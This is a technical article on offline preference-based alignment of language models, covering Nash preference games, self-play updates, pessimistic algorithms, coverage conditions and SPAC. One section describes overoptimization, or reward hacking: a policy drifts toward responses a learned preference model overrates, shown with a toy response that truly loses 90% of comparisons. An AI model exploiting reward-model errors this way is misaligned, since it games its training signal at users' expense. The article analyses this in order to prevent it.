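# Scalable pessimistic self-play algorithms for offline alignment with general preferences

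## Offline preference data, preference games and pessimism

Offline alignment with general preferences fine-tunes a language model on a fixed set of pairwise human judgments, without assuming that each response has a score. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers ask people to choose between two responses to the same prompt and train the model to produce more of what they prefer. The usual version converts these comparisons into a numerical reward, while the general version uses them directly to look for a model that no other model beats on average. Because nobody collects new judgments during training, the model can drift toward responses that no one has judged, where the estimates may be badly wrong. Pessimistic algorithms guard against this by valuing a model at the low end of the range consistent with the data. Self-play, in which the model competes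 with copies of itself, makes the search computationally feasible.

### From comparisons to a preference model

A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, such as a language model, is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, formalize data collection as follows. A prompt is drawn from a fixed distribution, a data policy $\pi_{\text{data}}$ produces two responses to it, and an annotator picks the one they prefer. The data policy is often the model that training will start from, but it may be a stronger one. The annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, and this function is called the general preference model. It averages over annotators, so a value of 0.7 may mean that every annotator prefers $y$ 70% of the time or that 70% of annotators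 always prefer it.

Nobody observes $P$ directly. The standard approach is to estimate it by maximum likelihood, which picks as $\hat P$ the candidate function that maximizes the sum of $\log \hat P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the recorded winner and $y_l$ the loser. A language model can serve as $\hat P$. Ye and colleagues give the model both responses, labelled A and B, train it to output the winner's label, and use the probability of "A" as the estimate. They randomize the order of the responses because such a model may favour whichever comes first.

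The Bradley–Terry model is a special case. It gives each response a scalar reward $r(x, y)$ and sets

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time, and a response whose reward is one unit higher is preferred 73% of the time. The usual pipeline fits $r$ by maximum likelihood and then trains the policy for high expected reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but relies on the same formula.

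The formula assumes that every response has a score on a single scale, and that the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If $y$ beats $y'$ 73% of the time and $y'$ beats $y''$ 73% of the time, the formula implies that $y$ beats $y''$ 88% of the time, even if annotators comparing $y$ and $y''$ directly would prefer $y$ at a different rate.

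### A cycle that no reward can express

Real preferences can violate this without anyone being irrational. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three annotators and three responses. One annotator ranks them $y_3, y_1, y_2$ from best to worst, another $y_2, y_3, y_1$, and the last $y_1, y_2, y_3$. Each ranking is perfectly consistent. Pick an annotator at random, though, and the chance that the row response beats the column response is:

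| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| $y_2$ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| $y_3$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Response $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$, and $y_3$ beats $y_1$. To represent this cycle, a reward function would need $r(y_1) > r(y_2) > r(y_3) > r(y_1)$, which is impossible.

If one fits a Bradley–Terry model anyway, Munos and colleagues prove that the best fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. If all three responses appear equally often, each wins half its contests and all get the same reward. If $y_1$ makes up half of the sample and the others a quarter each, the average win rates become 0.50 for $y_1$, 0.46 for $y_2$ and 0.54 for $y_3$. The reward is then highest for $y_3$, only because it usually beats $y_1$, the most common response in the sample. A policy that maximizes this reward always answers $y_3$,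 and so loses to $y_2$ two times in three.

The alternative is to ask for a mixture that nothing beats. Let a policy choose the three responses with probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$. From the table, the win rates against this policy are

$$y_1:\ \tfrac12 + \tfrac{p_2 - p_3}{6}, \qquad y_2:\ \tfrac12 + \tfrac{p_3 - p_1}{6}, \qquad y_3:\ \tfrac12 + \tfrac{p_1 - p_2}{6}.$$

The policy is unbeatable only if none of the three fractions is positive. They sum to zero, so all must be zero, which gives $p_1 = p_2 = p_3 = 1/3$. This is the Nash policy of the example, which social choice theorists call the minimax winner or von Neumann winner.

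The mixture also changes less abruptly when the population changes slightly. In a similar example, Munos and colleagues vary the shares of three annotator types by a small amount $\epsilon$ around one third. The reward-maximizing policy jumps from always giving one response to always giving another as $\epsilon$ changes sign, while the Nash probabilities shift in proportion to $\epsilon$. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when some reward function does explain the preferences, the minimax winner coincides with the policy that is optimal for that reward.

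### The preference game

The search for an unbeatable policy is a two-player game. One player picks $\pi$, the other picks $\pi'$, and each receives the probability that its response wins. In practice both players also pay for straying from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model that training starts from. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the chance that a response drawn from $\pi$ beats one drawn from $\pi'$, averaged over prompts. The first player's payoff is

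$$J(\pi, \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first player maximizes $J$ and the second minimizes it. The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The regularization weight $\tau > 0$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The second player's penalty has a plus sign because that player minimizes $J$, so a term that raises $J$ penalizes it.

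One of two responses must win, so $P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1$. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes this identity in matrix form, where the matrix of win probabilities plus its transpose is the all-ones matrix. The penalties cancel in the corresponding sum for $J$, so $J(\pi, \pi') + J(\pi', \pi) = 1$ and the game is symmetric between the two players. When $\tau > 0$, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy $\pi^*$.

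A policy playing itself scores exactly 1/2, and no opponent can push $\pi^*$ lower, so $J(\pi^*, \pi) \ge 1/2$ for every $\pi$. Written out as a win rate, this says

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ \ge\ \tfrac12 - \tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

A rival can beat the Nash policy only by moving further from the reference, and $\tau$ limits the size of its advantage. The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the highest payoff any opponent can get against the policy minus the lowest payoff the policy can get against any opponent, and it is zero only at $\pi^*$.

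Regularization can make playing the game and maximizing reward lead to different policies, even where Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Munos and colleagues take three responses $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ with rewards $0$, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, and allow only policies that give $y_1$ twice the probability of $y_2$, a hard constraint that stands in for a strong KL penalty. The mixture of two thirds $y_1$ and one third $y_2$ has the highest expected reward, 0.73 against 0.69 for always answering $y_3$. Yet $y_3$ beats that mixture with probability 50/99. The two objectives disagree because a larger reward gap always adds to expected reward, but can raise the probability of winning only up to 1.

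### One policy playing itself

The standard way to solve such a game is to train two players against each other. For language models, this requires keeping two large networks in memory, and adversarial training is unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that the game's symmetry makes the second player redundant. Suppose both players start from the same policy and run the same no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. A classical theorem guarantees that their average policies converge to an equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric and the players start with identical policies, they face identical losses and make identical updates in every round, so a single policy can be trained against itself.

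Replacing the policy each round by its best response to the current version does not work. In the cycle above, the best response to $y_1$ is $y_3$, the best response to $y_3$ is $y_2$, and the best response to $y_2$ is $y_1$ again. The multiplicative-weights update takes a partial step instead. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, write it as

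$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \ \propto\ \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big),$$

where $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the win rate of $y$ against responses from the current policy and $\eta$ is a step size. Each response keeps its old probability, scaled up according to how often it wins, and a final division makes the probabilities sum to one.

With $\eta = 1$ and starting probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the win rates in the cycle are the 0.50, 0.46 and 0.54 computed earlier, and one step changes the probabilities to roughly 0.50, 0.24 and 0.26. The response $y_3$ gains probability because it beats $y_1$, the most likely response. In the next round $y_1$ starts to lose probability, because $y_3$, which beats it, is now more likely than $y_2$, which it beats. The current policy can keep circling the equilibrium in this way, but the average policy over rounds converges.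 Wu and colleagues bound the average policy's duality gap by a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds.

Adding the KL penalty changes the step to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \ \propto\ \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\eta\tau}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\eta\tau}\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big).$$

The pull toward $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ damps the circling. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, prove that the latest policy now approaches $\pi^*$ on its own, at a rate of $1/T$ in KL divergence, if the step sizes shrink suitably and no policy along the way departs too far from the reference. That matters for large models, since averaging over rounds would mean storing every earlier version. The update stands still exactly when

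$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)/\tau\big),$$

the equation by which Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, characterize the Nash policy.

Computing these steps exactly is infeasible because the normalizing sum runs over every possible text. Practical methods instead sample responses from the current policy, estimate their win rates, and use regression to fit the new policy's log-probabilities to the update.

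### Why a fixed dataset leads to overoptimization

So far the win probabilities were the true ones. In the offline setting, a learned estimate $\hat P$ replaces them. The policy may write new responses during self-play, but $\hat P$ determines the outcome of every comparison. This would be harmless with unlimited data because, as Munos and colleagues point out, the maximum-likelihood value for each pair is then the true preference probability, however often the pair occurs in the sample. When data is limited, the accuracy of $\hat P$ on a pair depends on how many comparisons in the dataset are close to that pair.

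Suppose the cycle gains a response $y_4$ that no annotator ever saw. Any annotator would reject it nine times out of ten, but $\hat P$ extrapolates that it beats each of the others with probability 0.7. Without regularization, the Nash policy of the learned game always answers $y_4$, which appears to beat the old mixture 70% of the time but really does so only 10% of the time. Self-play moves toward this policy because every round multiplies the weight of $y_4$ by more than that of its competitors. Underestimating $y_4$ would have done much less harm, because the policy would only have avoided a response it didn't need. Optimization favors responses that $\hat P$ overrates, and stronger optimization finds more of them. This is called overoptimization, reward hacking or preference hacking.

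The usual remedy is the KL penalty already in the game. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produced the data, $\hat P$ should be most reliable near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it makes sense to keep the policy close to it. But a different policy may have produced the data. Even if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ did, *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) calls the penalty a blunt tool, because KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved regardless of how uncertain $\hat P$ is about the region it has moved to.

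A penalty strong enough to suppress a spurious improvement suppresses a genuine one equally, because the fixed-point equation contains only $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $\hat P$ and $\tau$. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give each of the four responses probability 1/4. Under the learned model, $y_4$ ends up more likely than each of the others by a factor of $e^{0.2/\tau}$, so its probability is 71% at $\tau = 0.1$ and 29% at $\tau = 1$. If a thousand careful comparisons had established the 0.7, so that $y_4$ really was the best response, the policy would still give it only 29% at $\tau = 1$.

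### Pessimism

The amount of evidence also matters, which is easiest to see with scalar rewards and no opponent. Suppose people rate responses as good or bad. Response A has 400 ratings, 70% of them good. Response B has four ratings, three of them good, though only 40% of people like it. Choosing the response with the higher average rating would pick B. A response that 40% of people like gets at least three good ratings out of four about 18% of the time, and with twenty such responses, the chance that at least one does is 98%. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) makes the same point about the "empirical best arm", the option with the highest observed average, which may be a rarely tried option that overtook the best one by chance.

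Pessimism replaces each average with a lower confidence bound, which is the average minus an error margin that shrinks as ratings accumulate. With a margin of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ ratings, A scores $0.70 - 0.05 = 0.65$ and B scores $0.75 - 0.50 = 0.25$, so the rule picks A, even though B may still turn out to be excellent. Formal versions widen the margin by a logarithmic factor so that all the bounds hold at once with high probability.

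The guarantee takes one line. Let $r$ be the true value of a response, $b$ its error margin, $y^\star$ the truly best response and $\hat y$ the chosen one. If every average lies within its margin of the truth, then

$$r(\hat y) \ \ge\ \text{bound}(\hat y) \ \ge\ \text{bound}(y^\star) \ \ge\ r(y^\star) - 2b(y^\star).$$

The loss depends only on how well the data cover the best response. Any number of bad responses can lack ratings without affecting it, because a wide margin keeps them from being chosen. But if we choose the response with the highest average rating, a single badly estimated response can lead to a bad choice.

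A learned preference model does not keep a separate count for each response, so its uncertainty is represented by a plausible set, which contains all the preference models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. A pessimistic learner evaluates each policy under the model in this set that is least favourable to it. In a game, the policy must then perform well against the worst opponent and the worst plausible model together. This breaks the symmetry that let self-play run with little computation, because the model least favourable to one player is generally not the least favourable to the other.

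### How much the data must cover

Single-policy coverage requires the data policy to produce the target policy's responses often enough. The inequality above shows why this suffices with scalar rewards. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the condition through a concentrability coefficient, which in this simple setting is one divided by the best response's share of the data. If the coefficient is 10, a tenth of the ratings concern the best response, and its margin is about $\sqrt{10}$ times as wide as it would be if all the ratings concerned it.

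Single-policy coverage is not enough for games. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) prove this with a game in which each player has two actions. The first player receives 0.25 for the pair $(a_1, b_1)$, 0.5 for $(a_1, b_2)$ and 0.75 for $(a_2, b_2)$. The data establish these three values but contain nothing on $(a_2, b_1)$. If that payoff is 0, the equilibrium is $(a_1, b_1)$, but if it is 1, the equilibrium is $(a_2, b_2)$. The dataset covers both candidates, but more data of the same kind could not determine which is correct. The problem is even clearer in a preference game whose Nash policy always gives the same response. Data covering only that policy compare the response with itself, and since it wins half the time by definition, these comparisons provide no information.

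Unilateral coverage requires the data to cover the Nash policy paired with every possible opponent, because the learner needs to know how its target policy fares against challengers. Cui and Du show that no weaker condition on the data suffices for zero-sum games in general. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) states the condition in terms of candidate payoff functions. Any two that nearly agree on the data must also nearly agree, on average, when the Nash policy meets any opponent. A model that generalizes well can meet this condition with far fewer comparisons than there are pairs. The condition is still very hard to meet for language models, since the possible opponents include policies that write text unlike anything an annotator has read.

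## Pessimistic equilibrium learning with a set of plausible preference models

Most practical methods try to approximate Pessimistic Equilibrium Learning from Human Feedback, an algorithm by Ye and colleagues. It returns the policy that does best against the strongest opponent under the least favourable preference model that the data allow. The algorithm has a clean guarantee, but nobody knows how to run it on a language model, and Ye and colleagues doubt that real datasets meet its coverage condition.

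### The algorithm

The learner starts with $n$ comparisons and a class $\mathcal P$ of candidate preference models. Ye and colleagues assume that the class is finite and contains the true model $P$. The learner fits $\hat P$ by maximum likelihood, then keeps every candidate $Q$ whose predictions stay close to those of $\hat P$ on the pairs in the dataset:

$$\widehat{\mathcal P} = \Big\{ Q \in \mathcal P : \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(Q(y_i \succ y_i' \mid x_i) - \hat P(y_i \succ y_i' \mid x_i)\big)^2 \le L \Big\}, \qquad L = \log\frac{|\mathcal P|}{\delta}.$$

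Here $|\mathcal P|$ is the number of candidates and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, $L$ is about 16.8.

Suppose annotators compared responses A and B 550 times and A won 62.5% of the comparisons. A candidate that agrees with $\hat P$ on all other pairs can use the whole allowance of 16.8 on this one, so its value for $P(A \succ B)$ can differ from 0.625 by up to $\sqrt{16.8/550} \approx 0.175$, which gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.80. Pairs that never occur in the data don't count toward the allowance, so a candidate can assign them any value the class permits.

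The allowance is large enough to keep the true model in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof compares each candidate's log-likelihood with the true model's. A wrong model's log-likelihood tends to be lower by about the summed squared distance between the two models' predictions, and chance can reduce this gap by only about $L$ for any candidate. Since $\hat P$ has the highest likelihood, its log-likelihood is at least as high as the true model's, so its summed squared distance from the truth is at most about $L$.

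The last step is to choose the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ \min_{Q \in \widehat{\mathcal P}}\ J_Q(\pi, \pi'),$$

where $J_Q$ is the regularized payoff of the preference game with $Q$ in place of $P$. Ye and colleagues also analyse a variant that subtracts an uncertainty bonus from $\hat P$ instead of keeping a set.

### The guarantee

The Nash policy's payoff against itself is 1/2. Ye and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the worst true payoff of $\hat\pi$ falls short of this by at most

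$$\tfrac12 - \min_{\pi'} J(\hat\pi, \pi') \ \le\ 4\sqrt{\frac{2\,L\,C}{n}},$$

with the coverage coefficient

$$C = \max_{\pi'}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal P}\ \frac{\big(Q(\pi^* \succ \pi') - \hat P(\pi^* \succ \pi')\big)^2}{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(y \succ y' \mid x) - \hat P(y \succ y' \mid x))^2\big]}.$$

The proof resembles the one-line argument for scalar rewards. Write $\underline J(\pi, \pi')$ for the lowest payoff that any plausible model gives to $\pi$ against $\pi'$, and let $\tilde\pi$ be the opponent that makes $\underline J(\pi^*, \cdot)$ smallest. Then

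$$\min_{\pi'} J(\hat\pi, \pi') \ \ge\ \min_{\pi'} \underline J(\hat\pi, \pi') \ \ge\ \underline J(\pi^*, \tilde\pi) \ \ge\ J(\pi^*, \tilde\pi) - \text{error} \ \ge\ \tfrac12 - \text{error}.$$

The first inequality holds because the true model is in the plausible set. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the best pessimistic value of all policies, including $\pi^*$. The error is the gap between the true and the pessimistic payoff of $\pi^*$ against $\tilde\pi$, and the chain ends at 1/2 because no opponent can push the Nash policy's payoff below that. So the only estimation error that matters is in the Nash policy's matches, and the learner may know very little about how other policies fare against each other.

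The formula bounds this error. On pairs like those in the dataset, a plausible model's mean squared distance from $\hat P$ is of order $L/n$. The coefficient $C$ converts that distance into a squared error in the Nash policy's win rate against an opponent, and taking the square root gives the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. With $L = 16.8$, a shortfall of at most 0.05 requires about 215,000 comparisons if $C = 1$ and 21.5 million if $C = 100$. The number of candidates matters much less, since going from a million to a trillion raises $L$ only from 16.8 to 30.6. For infinite classes such as neural networks, a covering number replaces $|\mathcal P|$ and counts how many models suffice to approximate the whole class.

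The search for $\hat\pi$ is pessimistic, but the bound applies to the true game, which is still symmetric. If both players use $\hat\pi$, the duality gap is therefore at most twice the bound.

### Where the coverage condition comes from

The maximum over $\pi'$ in $C$ is the unilateral condition of Cui and Du. They worked with games that have finitely many actions and stated the condition through ratios of probabilities. For a preference game with one prompt, their coefficient is

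$$C_{\text{uni}} = \max_{\pi',\,y,\,y'}\ \frac{\pi^*(y)\,\pi'(y')}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{data}}(y')}.$$

The opponent can put all its probability on one response, so $C_{\text{uni}}$ is at least a million if the data policy writes some response only once in a million samples. The coefficient of Ye and colleagues is never larger and can be far smaller, because it compares prediction errors instead of probabilities, and a model may generalize well to rare responses.

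Unilateral coverage is still a much weaker condition than covering every pair. If there are 1,000 possible responses and the Nash policy always gives the same one, unilateral coverage requires data on 999 of the 499,500 pairs. Cui and Du show that covering the target against each single response is enough, because any mixed opponent is a combination of single responses.

Their proof that covering the Nash policy alone is not enough does not apply directly to preferences, because the payoffs in their example violate the rule that the two players' win probabilities sum to one. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves the result for preferences, using two games that the data cannot distinguish. In both, some Nash policy is at most twice as likely to give any response as the data policy, and the learner knows that the true model is one of two. Yet for any algorithm and any amount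 of data, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the games, on a scale where a certain win counts as 1 and a certain loss as −1.

In a later version of the analysis, Ye and colleagues soften the requirement. Let $C(\pi')$ be the coverage coefficient for one particular opponent, without the maximum. The same algorithm satisfies

$$\tfrac12 - \min_{\pi'} J(\hat\pi, \pi') \ \le\ \min_{\pi'} \Big\{ 4\sqrt{\frac{2\,L\,C(\pi')}{n}} \;+\; \underline J(\pi^*, \pi') - \underline J(\pi^*, \tilde\pi) \Big\}.$$

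The bound can now use whichever opponent gives the smallest total. Choosing $\tilde\pi$ makes the final difference zero, so the data need to cover only the Nash policy against this one opponent. If the data cover $\tilde\pi$ badly, a better-covered opponent may give a smaller bound, even though it is weaker under the pessimistic payoff.

How much this helps depends on the KL penalty. Suppose the plausible set allows the Nash policy to lose every time to responses outside the data, while it wins half the time against the rest. Without a penalty, an opponent who always gives such a response brings the pessimistic payoff to zero. Every well-covered opponent is then weaker by about 1/2, and the bound is vacuous. In a three-response example of this kind by Gupta and colleagues, the algorithm gives half its probability to a response that appears in no comparison. With a penalty, moving away from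 $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ counts against the opponent. At $\tau = 0.1$, if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the uncovered responses a total probability of 1%, replacing the strongest opponent with one that avoids them loosens the bound by about 0.09. If the total is 0.01%, the bound loosens by about 0.0015.

### Why one policy can no longer play itself

A small example shows how pessimism breaks the symmetry behind self-play. Take the plausible range from 0.45 to 0.80 for $P(A \succ B)$, and leave out the KL penalty. The lowest plausible win rate of A against B is 0.45. The lowest for B against A is $1 - 0.80 = 0.20$. The two add up to 0.65, although under any single model they would add up to 1. The pessimistic payoffs of the row response against the column response are:

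| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The best pessimistic policy answers A with probability 6/7, which guarantees a win rate of 0.457 whichever response the opponent gives. The opponent's equilibrium strategy in this table is to answer B with probability 6/7, so a single policy cannot play both roles.

Two simple ways of keeping self-play also fail. The first is to choose the least favourable model while the policy plays itself, which makes pessimism ineffective because a policy beats itself exactly half the time under every preference model. The second is to run the usual multiplicative update on the table. If the starting policy answers A less than 1/7 of the time, B scores higher than A in every round, and the policy ends up always answering B, with a guaranteed win rate of only 0.20. From a starting probability above 1/7, it ends up always answering A, which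 guarantees 0.45. The outcome depends on the starting point because a response compared with itself scores exactly 0.50, while pessimism lowers the score of every other comparison, so a response scores higher the more often the policy already gives it.

Cui and Du avoid the problem by solving two separate games. They subtract an error margin from every payoff to find the first player's policy, and add the margin to every payoff to find the second player's. In a preference game, solving one of the two is enough, since the true game is symmetric and both players can use the same policy. But finding that policy still requires an opponent that behaves differently from it, so training loses the efficiency of self-play.

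### Why the algorithm does not run on a language model

The pessimistic game is easy to solve for a small table. Each entry has its own count and margin, so the learner can compute all the lower values in advance and pass them to a standard solver. In *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) still do this for games such as auctions, in which players hold private information. They solve the resulting games by linear programming and obtain the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate under a version of Cui and Du's condition.

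The plausible set of Ye and colleagues does not split up this way, because all pairs share one allowance. Lowering the win rate on one pair leaves less room to lower it on another, and the most damaging way to divide the allowance depends on both policies. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, explain why a shared allowance is hard to handle even when $\pi$ is fixed. They measure the distance between models by KL divergence, but the difficulty is the same. For a given model $Q$, the best opponent has a closed form. Substituting it into the payoff leaves the problem of minimizing

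$$-\tau \log \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(-Q(\pi \succ y)/\tau\big)$$

over the plausible models, plus a term that does not depend on $Q$. This expression is concave in $Q$. A concave function can have a separate local minimum at each of many corners of the set, so moving downhill may end at the wrong one, and finding the lowest is NP-hard in general. Treating the opponent and the model as a single adversary does not help either. The payoff multiplies the opponent's probabilities by the model's, and the minimax theorem and the uniqueness of the equilibrium no longer apply.

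If the candidates are neural networks, it is easy to check whether one belongs to the set by running it on the dataset and adding up the squared differences from $\hat P$. Finding the worst member is much harder, because the search covers all possible settings of billions of weights, and scoring even one candidate against $\pi$ requires its best opponent, whose formula sums over every possible text. Ye and colleagues prove what the exact solution would achieve, but give no procedure for finding it. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* calls the algorithm computationally inefficient for this reason. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues wrote that nobody had tested the max-min-min objective empirically and that no practical strategy for it was apparent. They solved their own exact objectives only by brute force, in games with three responses.

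### Doubts about coverage and the turn to online data

Even with unlimited computing power, the guarantee is useful only if $C$ is moderate. Ye and colleagues think that it "probably explodes" for language models. They cite a 2022 report by Bai and colleagues on training an assistant, where the average density ratio between the trained policy and its starting model is more than $\exp(25)$, or about 70 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4, over 15,000 prompts, between Gemma-7B-it, which writes the responses, and Gemma-2B-it, the model to be aligned. A log-ratio of that size means that one model is about $10^{198}$ times more likely than the other to write a given response, so the policy is far from the data before training begins.

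These numbers rule out a useful guarantee based on probability ratios, but they are weaker evidence about $C$. Small wording choices can make the probabilities of long responses differ enormously while hardly affecting which response people prefer. If every candidate model ignored such differences, $C$ could stay small. Nobody can check this directly, because $C$ depends on the unknown Nash policy and on every opponent it might meet. With a flexible neural network, there is little reason to expect all the candidates that agree on the data to agree on unfamiliar text, so the pessimism of Ye and colleagues seems reasonable, although their measurements are not conclusive.

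They responded by collecting new comparisons during training. In each round of their online algorithm, the main policy is the Nash policy of the current $\hat P$, computed without pessimism. A second policy, the enhancer, is chosen so that the candidate models disagree as much as possible about whether its responses beat the main policy's. Annotators compare the two policies' responses, and the learner refits $\hat P$. The number of rounds needed depends on the complexity of the model class, not on how well an existing dataset covers the opponents.

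Ye and colleagues implemented only this online version, and approximated the enhancer by taking the best of four responses sampled from the main policy. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model and used a preference model based on LLaMA3-8B in place of human annotators. They compared the result with a policy trained offline with IPO, which fits a policy directly to the comparisons. After three rounds, the online policy won 78% of the time according to the same preference model. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares responses with its own, the online policy's win rate was 17.67%, against 9.36% for the offline policy. The online policy learned from labels on its own new responses, and the offline one used no pessimism, so the experiment supports collecting fresh data but doesn't test what pessimism could achieve with a fixed dataset.

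## SPAC: self-play against an adversarial critic

SPAC gives up general preferences to get an algorithm that runs on a language model. In *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds, so every response has a true reward $r^\star(x,y)$, and they look for the policy with the highest expected reward. The two players are a policy and a critic, which is a reward function chosen to make the policy look as bad as possible while still fitting the annotators' choices. There is no second policy, but the name "self-play" still fits because the practical version computes the critic from two successive versions of the policy.

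### Pessimism about an average

Pointwise pessimism puts a separate lower bound on the reward of every response. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give a clear example. They estimate a reward $\hat r$, subtract an error margin $m(x,y)$ from it, and obtain the policy

$$\pi(y \mid x) \ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y) - m(x,y)}{\tau}\right).$$

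When there are only a few possible responses, the margin can be calculated from the number of comparisons linking each response to the others. Neural networks have no such counts, and nobody knows how to construct a usable confidence region for one. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier algorithms that have good guarantees but require several nested optimizations over such regions. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also notes that researchers consider this approach unscalable for language models.

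SPAC uses on-average pessimism, which requires much less. The critic $f$ only has to underestimate the expected reward of the current policy:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[f(x,y)] \ \le\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r^\star(x,y)].$$

It may badly overrate a response that the policy rarely gives. Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, SPAC measures both sides relative to the responses in the dataset. Write

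$$A_f(\pi) = \mathbb E_{y \sim \pi}[f(x,y)] - \mathbb E_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{data}}}[f(x,y')]$$

for the policy's advantage under $f$, averaged over prompts. The requirement is then that $A_f(\pi)$ be no larger than the true advantage $A_{r^\star}(\pi)$, up to a small error.

On-average pessimism can also be less conservative than pointwise pessimism. Suppose two reward functions fit the data equally well. One gives response B a reward of 1 and response C a reward of 0, and the other reverses these. Both give a familiar response 0.4. The pointwise lower bounds for B and C are 0, so a pointwise learner picks the familiar response. But a policy that answers B half the time and C half the time earns 0.5 on average under either function, and a learner that bounds only a policy's average reward can choose it.

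The distinction is less sharp than Ji and colleagues make it. They classify FREEHAND, an earlier algorithm by Zhan and colleagues, as pointwise. But as Kang and Oh write its objective, FREEHAND already chooses the policy with the highest average advantage under the least favourable plausible reward. In that case, SPAC changes how plausibility is enforced, replacing a hard constraint with a penalty that ordinary gradient descent can handle.

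### The game between policy and critic

The penalty is the usual loss for fitting a Bradley–Terry reward. If $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the chosen and rejected responses in comparison $i$, it is

$$\mathcal E(f) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\big(f(x_i,y_i^+) - f(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

In round $t$, the critic minimizes the policy's advantage plus $\lambda$ times this loss, and the policy then moves toward the responses that the critic rates highly:

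$$f_t = \arg\min_f\ \big\{A_f(\pi_t) + \lambda\,\mathcal E(f)\big\}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(f_t(x,y)/\eta\big).$$

The learner estimates the advantage by sampling a new response from $\pi_t$ for each prompt and comparing its score with that of a response from the dataset. The second formula is a mirror-descent step. It takes the same partial step as the multiplicative-weights update for preference games, but uses the critic's score instead of the win rate. Here $\eta$ divides the score, so a larger $\eta$ means a smaller step. After $T$ rounds the algorithm returns a uniform mixture of all the policies.

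Ji and colleagues derive this procedure from a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The policy is the leader and maximizes its advantage, given that the critic will respond with the least favourable score. Solving the game directly would require finding the critic's response to every candidate policy, whereas the alternating procedure needs only its response to the current one.

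Pessimism has no effect when a policy plays itself in a preference game. SPAC avoids this by comparing the policy with a fixed set of responses. A policy identical to $\pi_{\text{data}}$ still has an advantage of zero under every critic, but any other policy can have a negative advantage.

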